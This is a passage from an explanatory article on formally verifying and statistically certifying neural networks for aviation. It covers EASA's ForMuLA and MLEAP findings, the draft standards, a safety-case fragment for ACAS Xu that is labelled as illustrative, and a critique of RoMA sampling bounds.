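|---|---|---|
| Noise in a few readings hardly matters | For all inputs near a test point, the estimate stays close to the original one | 2 to 16 readings vary by 5–40% |
| The estimate responds correctly to wear | When readings shift in one direction, the estimate moves in the expected direction | Shifts of 5–20% |
| The estimate is plausible | If the inputs lie in given ranges, the estimate lies in an expected range | Several widths |

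The first property is called stability in the ForMuLA work and robustness in the benchmark. Engineers need all three kinds. A network that output "500 hours" for every bearing would be perfectly stable and its estimate would never move in the wrong direction, so only checking the property about plausible values would reveal the problem.

The requirements are global, meaning they apply to every possible bearing history. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, replaced each global property with a set of local ones, centred on the points of the test dataset. They first used abstract interpretation, a family of methods that includes bound propagation, to compute limits on the output, which may prove the property. They then used simulation to search for counterexamples. If the limits are too wide and the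 simulation finds no counterexample, the property has been tested but not proved, and a certifier should count such results separately from proofs.

Kirov and colleagues report that their numerical results confirm the approach is applicable, but they leave to future work how well the local properties represent the global ones. The gap could be large. Suppose 16 readings may each move by 40% of their range in either direction, the most generous setting in the benchmark. The resulting box spans at most 80% of each range, so it covers at most 0.8¹⁶, or about 2.8%, of the possible combinations of those readings. All other readings stay fixed at their values in the test point.

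EASA concluded that formal methods can assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for a set of its certification objectives. It named scale as the main obstacle, and the report recommends no particular tool. ForMuLA was a research project, so this conclusion does not mean that EASA approved the estimator. Makers can still infer that EASA is willing to consider this kind of evidence, and they would have little reason to pay for proofs that it might ignore.

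### What MLEAP added

A larger project for EASA, MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), followed up these results. The consortium was Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE, and Numalis, a company that sells verification software. Their case studies were speech recognition for air traffic control, detection of damage in photographs of aircraft, and ACAS Xu. *MLEAP Final Report* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, May 2024) compares three families of methods in its summary. One family, empirical methods, includes field trials and expert judgement.

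| What the certifier wants to know | Empirical | Statistical | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the trained network stable? | Limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
| Is the training procedure itself stable? | Unsuitable | Suitable | Unsuitable, too large |
| Does the network cope with corner cases? | For specific catastrophic scenarios | Suitable | Together with statistics |
| Which inputs matter to a decision? | Expert judgement | Unsuitable | Suitable, with empirical checks |
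| Which states can the system reach over time? | Unsuitable | Unsuitable | Suitable |
| Does the method scale? | Needs people | Yes, by sampling | Yes, but only locally |

Formal methods have the clearest advantage in the row about reachable states. For example, no number of simulated flights can show that an aircraft never comes within a given distance of another. But Galibert and colleagues also found that most properties that formal methods can prove are local, except for networks with few inputs, and that most of the tools are still academic. They recommend combining all three families. The ratings are the consortium's judgement before its experiments, and one of its members sells formal tools, but its conclusion about scale agrees with ForMuLA's.

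An international standard from 2023, ISO/IEC 24029-2, covers the same subject for any industry. It describes how to choose and apply formal methods to assess the robustness of a neural network, and it groups properties under headings such as stability, relevance (which inputs matter) and reachability. It is a guide to method, so it doesn't specify how large a disturbance an aircraft system must withstand.

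The word "robustness" can mislead because its meaning varies. Galibert and colleagues explain that ISO/IEC standards use it for good behaviour under any conditions, whereas EASA uses "stability" for regular inputs and "robustness" for adverse ones. What verification researchers call local robustness is usually stability in EASA's terms. A maker who proves it and reports "robustness verified" may therefore have met EASA's stability objective while appearing to have met its robustness objective.

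### The rules in late 2026

EASA has been developing its requirements in a series of concept papers. Issue 2, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work with people and act under their oversight (Level 2). The bearing estimator would probably belong to Level 1. The concept paper extends the usual development cycle with steps for managing data, training the network and verifying it. It then adds another round of verification for the inference model, the version that runs in the aircraft.

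Binding rules are still some way off. In November 2025, EASA proposed a first set of specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Under EASA's terms of reference, this work is based on Issue 2. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also released a draft of Issue 3, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human intervention.

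The industry standard that Cofer outlined, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States (AS6983 in earlier drafts), is also unfinished. A draft was in open consultation in August 2025. Sources have given different dates for the final version. In October 2026, the page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European working group, still listed the standard as a draft and gave the most recent target, 31 December 2026. Supporting material, including example applications and an analysis of reinforcement learning, should follow by 30 June 2027.

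As Cofer described the draft in 2023, makers must show that the inference model preserves the properties of the trained model. Rounding and conversion between file formats therefore matter for certification.

Cofer suggested two places to begin while the standards mature. For software whose failure would have only minor effects, the maker could treat the network as a black box and test it against its requirements. Networks with a small number of well-defined sensor inputs, such as ACAS Xu, might be usable even in the most critical applications, but the maker would have to justify the claim that they have no unintended behaviour, using formal methods, ordinary mathematics or extremely dense testing. Cofer did not expect networks that process images to meet this objective yet.

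### A fragment of a safety case

A safety case sets out the steps from a proof to the claim a certifier cares about. NASA (2024) has collected the kinds of evidence that learned components in aircraft need. The table sketches the part of a safety case that concerns property 3 of the ACAS Xu networks, which covers head-on encounters at short range.

| Step | Claim | Evidence | Assumption or weak point |
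|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Advising "clear of conflict" in these encounters would be wrong | Hazard analysis by specialists | The specialists considered every relevant variable |
| Property | The formal property covers every encounter in the requirement | Review in physical units, with test encounters inside and outside the limits | Reviewers tend to accept weak properties |
| Verdict | No input within the limits violates the property | Verifier's answer: "proved" | The verifier has no relevant bug |
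| Certificate | The verdict is correct | A separate program checks every step | The certificate covers the verifier's preprocessing |
| Deployment | The aircraft's computer gives the same advice | Matching file fingerprints, rounding analysis, tests on the hardware | The software applies no later optimisation |
| Use | Real inputs reach the right network accurately | Sensor specifications and a monitor | The monitor detects values outside the limits |

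The proof is correct, but the argument fails at the second step because the property covers heading deviations to only one side. The maker can add a second property for the other side or state a narrower requirement. Without the table, a certifier might see only an English sentence and the word "proved".

Even a repaired argument supports just one claim about the network's scores. To conclude that the aircraft avoids collisions, the maker would also need evidence about the pilot or autopilot, the aircraft's movements and the intruder's behaviour.

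### What a result statement could look like

A certifier also needs a short account of each result that can be understood without the supporting files. The following example is not from a real certification document. Katz and colleagues proved property 3 for this network, but the certificate, the safety margin and the rounding analysis are invented.

| Illustration | Result statement for ACAS Xu property 3 |
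|---|---|
| Plain claim | When an intruder is almost straight ahead, close, and flying towards the aircraft, this network never ranks "clear of conflict" best. A tie for best counts as a failure. |
| Distance | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of intruder | Up to 3.4 degrees to either side of straight ahead |
| Heading of intruder | Head-on, or up to 2.4 degrees off to one side only |
| Speeds | Own aircraft 980 to 1,200 feet per second; intruder 960 to 1,200 |
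| Share of operating domain | About 1 part in 40 million of this network's input space, by volume. Share of real encounters: unknown. |
| Model version | Network 1,1, for use when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and no vertical separation remains. The file's digital fingerprint goes here. |
| Verifier and checker | Marabou reported "proved". A separate checker accepted the whole certificate. Version numbers and settings go here. |
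| Arithmetic assumed | Exact real numbers. The aircraft uses 32-bit floating point. The proof includes a margin of 0.001 between scores, and rounding changes a score by less than 0.0001. |
| Not claimed | That following the advice prevents a collision; that the sensors are accurate; anything about the other 44 networks, or about intruders whose heading deviates to the other side. |

The share of the operating domain comes from multiplying the share of each input's range that the property covers:

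300/60,760 × 0.12/6.283 × 0.0416/6.283 × 220/1,100 × 240/1,200 ≈ 0.000000025

A property may reasonably cover only a small share of the input space, because the most dangerous encounters occupy a tiny part of it. But a handful of such properties leaves nearly all of the network's behaviour unexamined. For ACAS Xu, the certifier can fall back on a fuller specification, the lookup table that the networks replace. In 2021 Mathieu Damour and colleagues proposed a hybrid system that keeps parts of the table as a backup for the networks. Most learned systems have no such table, so the certifier would want to see safe regions or other measures of coverage alongside the individual proofs.

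The line about arithmetic matters because borderline verdicts can change with the software version. Ladner and colleagues had to specify exact versions for VNN-COMP 2026 to make those verdicts reproducible.

### Certifying by sampling instead

Some researchers would replace proofs with statistics. Levy and Perl argue in *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) that current AI laws require risk to be acceptable without defining acceptable risk or providing a way to measure it. They propose that a public authority first set the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of disturbances the system must withstand. The developer would then estimate the system's failure probability with a tool called RoMA, which Levy developed earlier with Guy Katz of the Reluplex project.

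RoMA creates many randomly altered versions of one input and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each version. If these scores follow a bell curve, or do so after a standard transformation, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often confidence in a wrong answer would exceed a set threshold. An extension, gRoMA, repeats this for many inputs of one category, such as images of pedestrians, and averages the results. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error of the average.

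The approach needs no access to the network's weights, works for networks of any size, and produces a failure rate. Safety engineers work with such rates because aviation standards allow a function to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours. A proof that covers only some inputs gives no failure rate for the others. Levy and Perl report that on the small ACAS Xu networks, where exact counting is possible, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the true probabilities. RoMA took less than 16 minutes, while exact counting took hours.

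That accuracy is too coarse for their example of an automatic braking system, where δ is one in a billion. A method that may be off by even a hundredth of a percentage point cannot distinguish one failure in a billion from one in ten thousand. The bell curve doesn't help much, because a probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the average, and an ordinary sample contains no points that far out. A good fit near the middle is therefore weak evidence about the rare failures that matter. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formal guarantee is lost when the scores do not follow the curve, as often happens when they add typing errors to a language model's input.

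Hoeffding's inequality needs enormous samples at this level. For 99% confidence and an error of at most one in a billion, the number of samples is

n = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

At a million images per second, this would take about 73,000 years. A simpler test that permits no failures still needs 4.6 billion independent samples. The units also don't match, because aviation's limit is per hour while RoMA estimates a probability per disturbed input. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour. The braking system is only a worked example, so it provides no evidence that a real one would pass.

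gRoMA also starts from images that the network already classifies correctly. A braking system that missed one pedestrian in twenty even without any disturbance could therefore get an excellent score. The developer would have to measure and report those misses separately.

The appeal to aviation is also weaker than it looks, because DO-178C does not assign failure rates to software. It relies on requirements, reviews and tests, largely because nobody can measure a failure rate of one in a billion hours by testing. Levy and Perl are right that formal verification is NP-complete, but their claim that it is intractable beyond a few thousand neurons is out of date for at least some properties. The 2026 proofs cover VGGNet16, which is far larger.

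Proofs are most useful for rare failures, which sampling can easily miss. Within its limits, a proof rules out even a failure that would occur once in a trillion inputs, and it holds however often each input occurs. Proofs and sampling can also support each other. Suppose a maker has proved that a network behaves correctly in a region that contains 99% of real encounters, and wants the overall failure rate to be at most one in a million. The failure rate in the remaining 1% must then be at most one in ten thousand. Showing this with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 samples without a failure, all drawn from outside the proved region, while sampling alone would need 4.6 million. The reduction depends on the proved region's share of real encounters, which the maker has to estimate from records of real flights.
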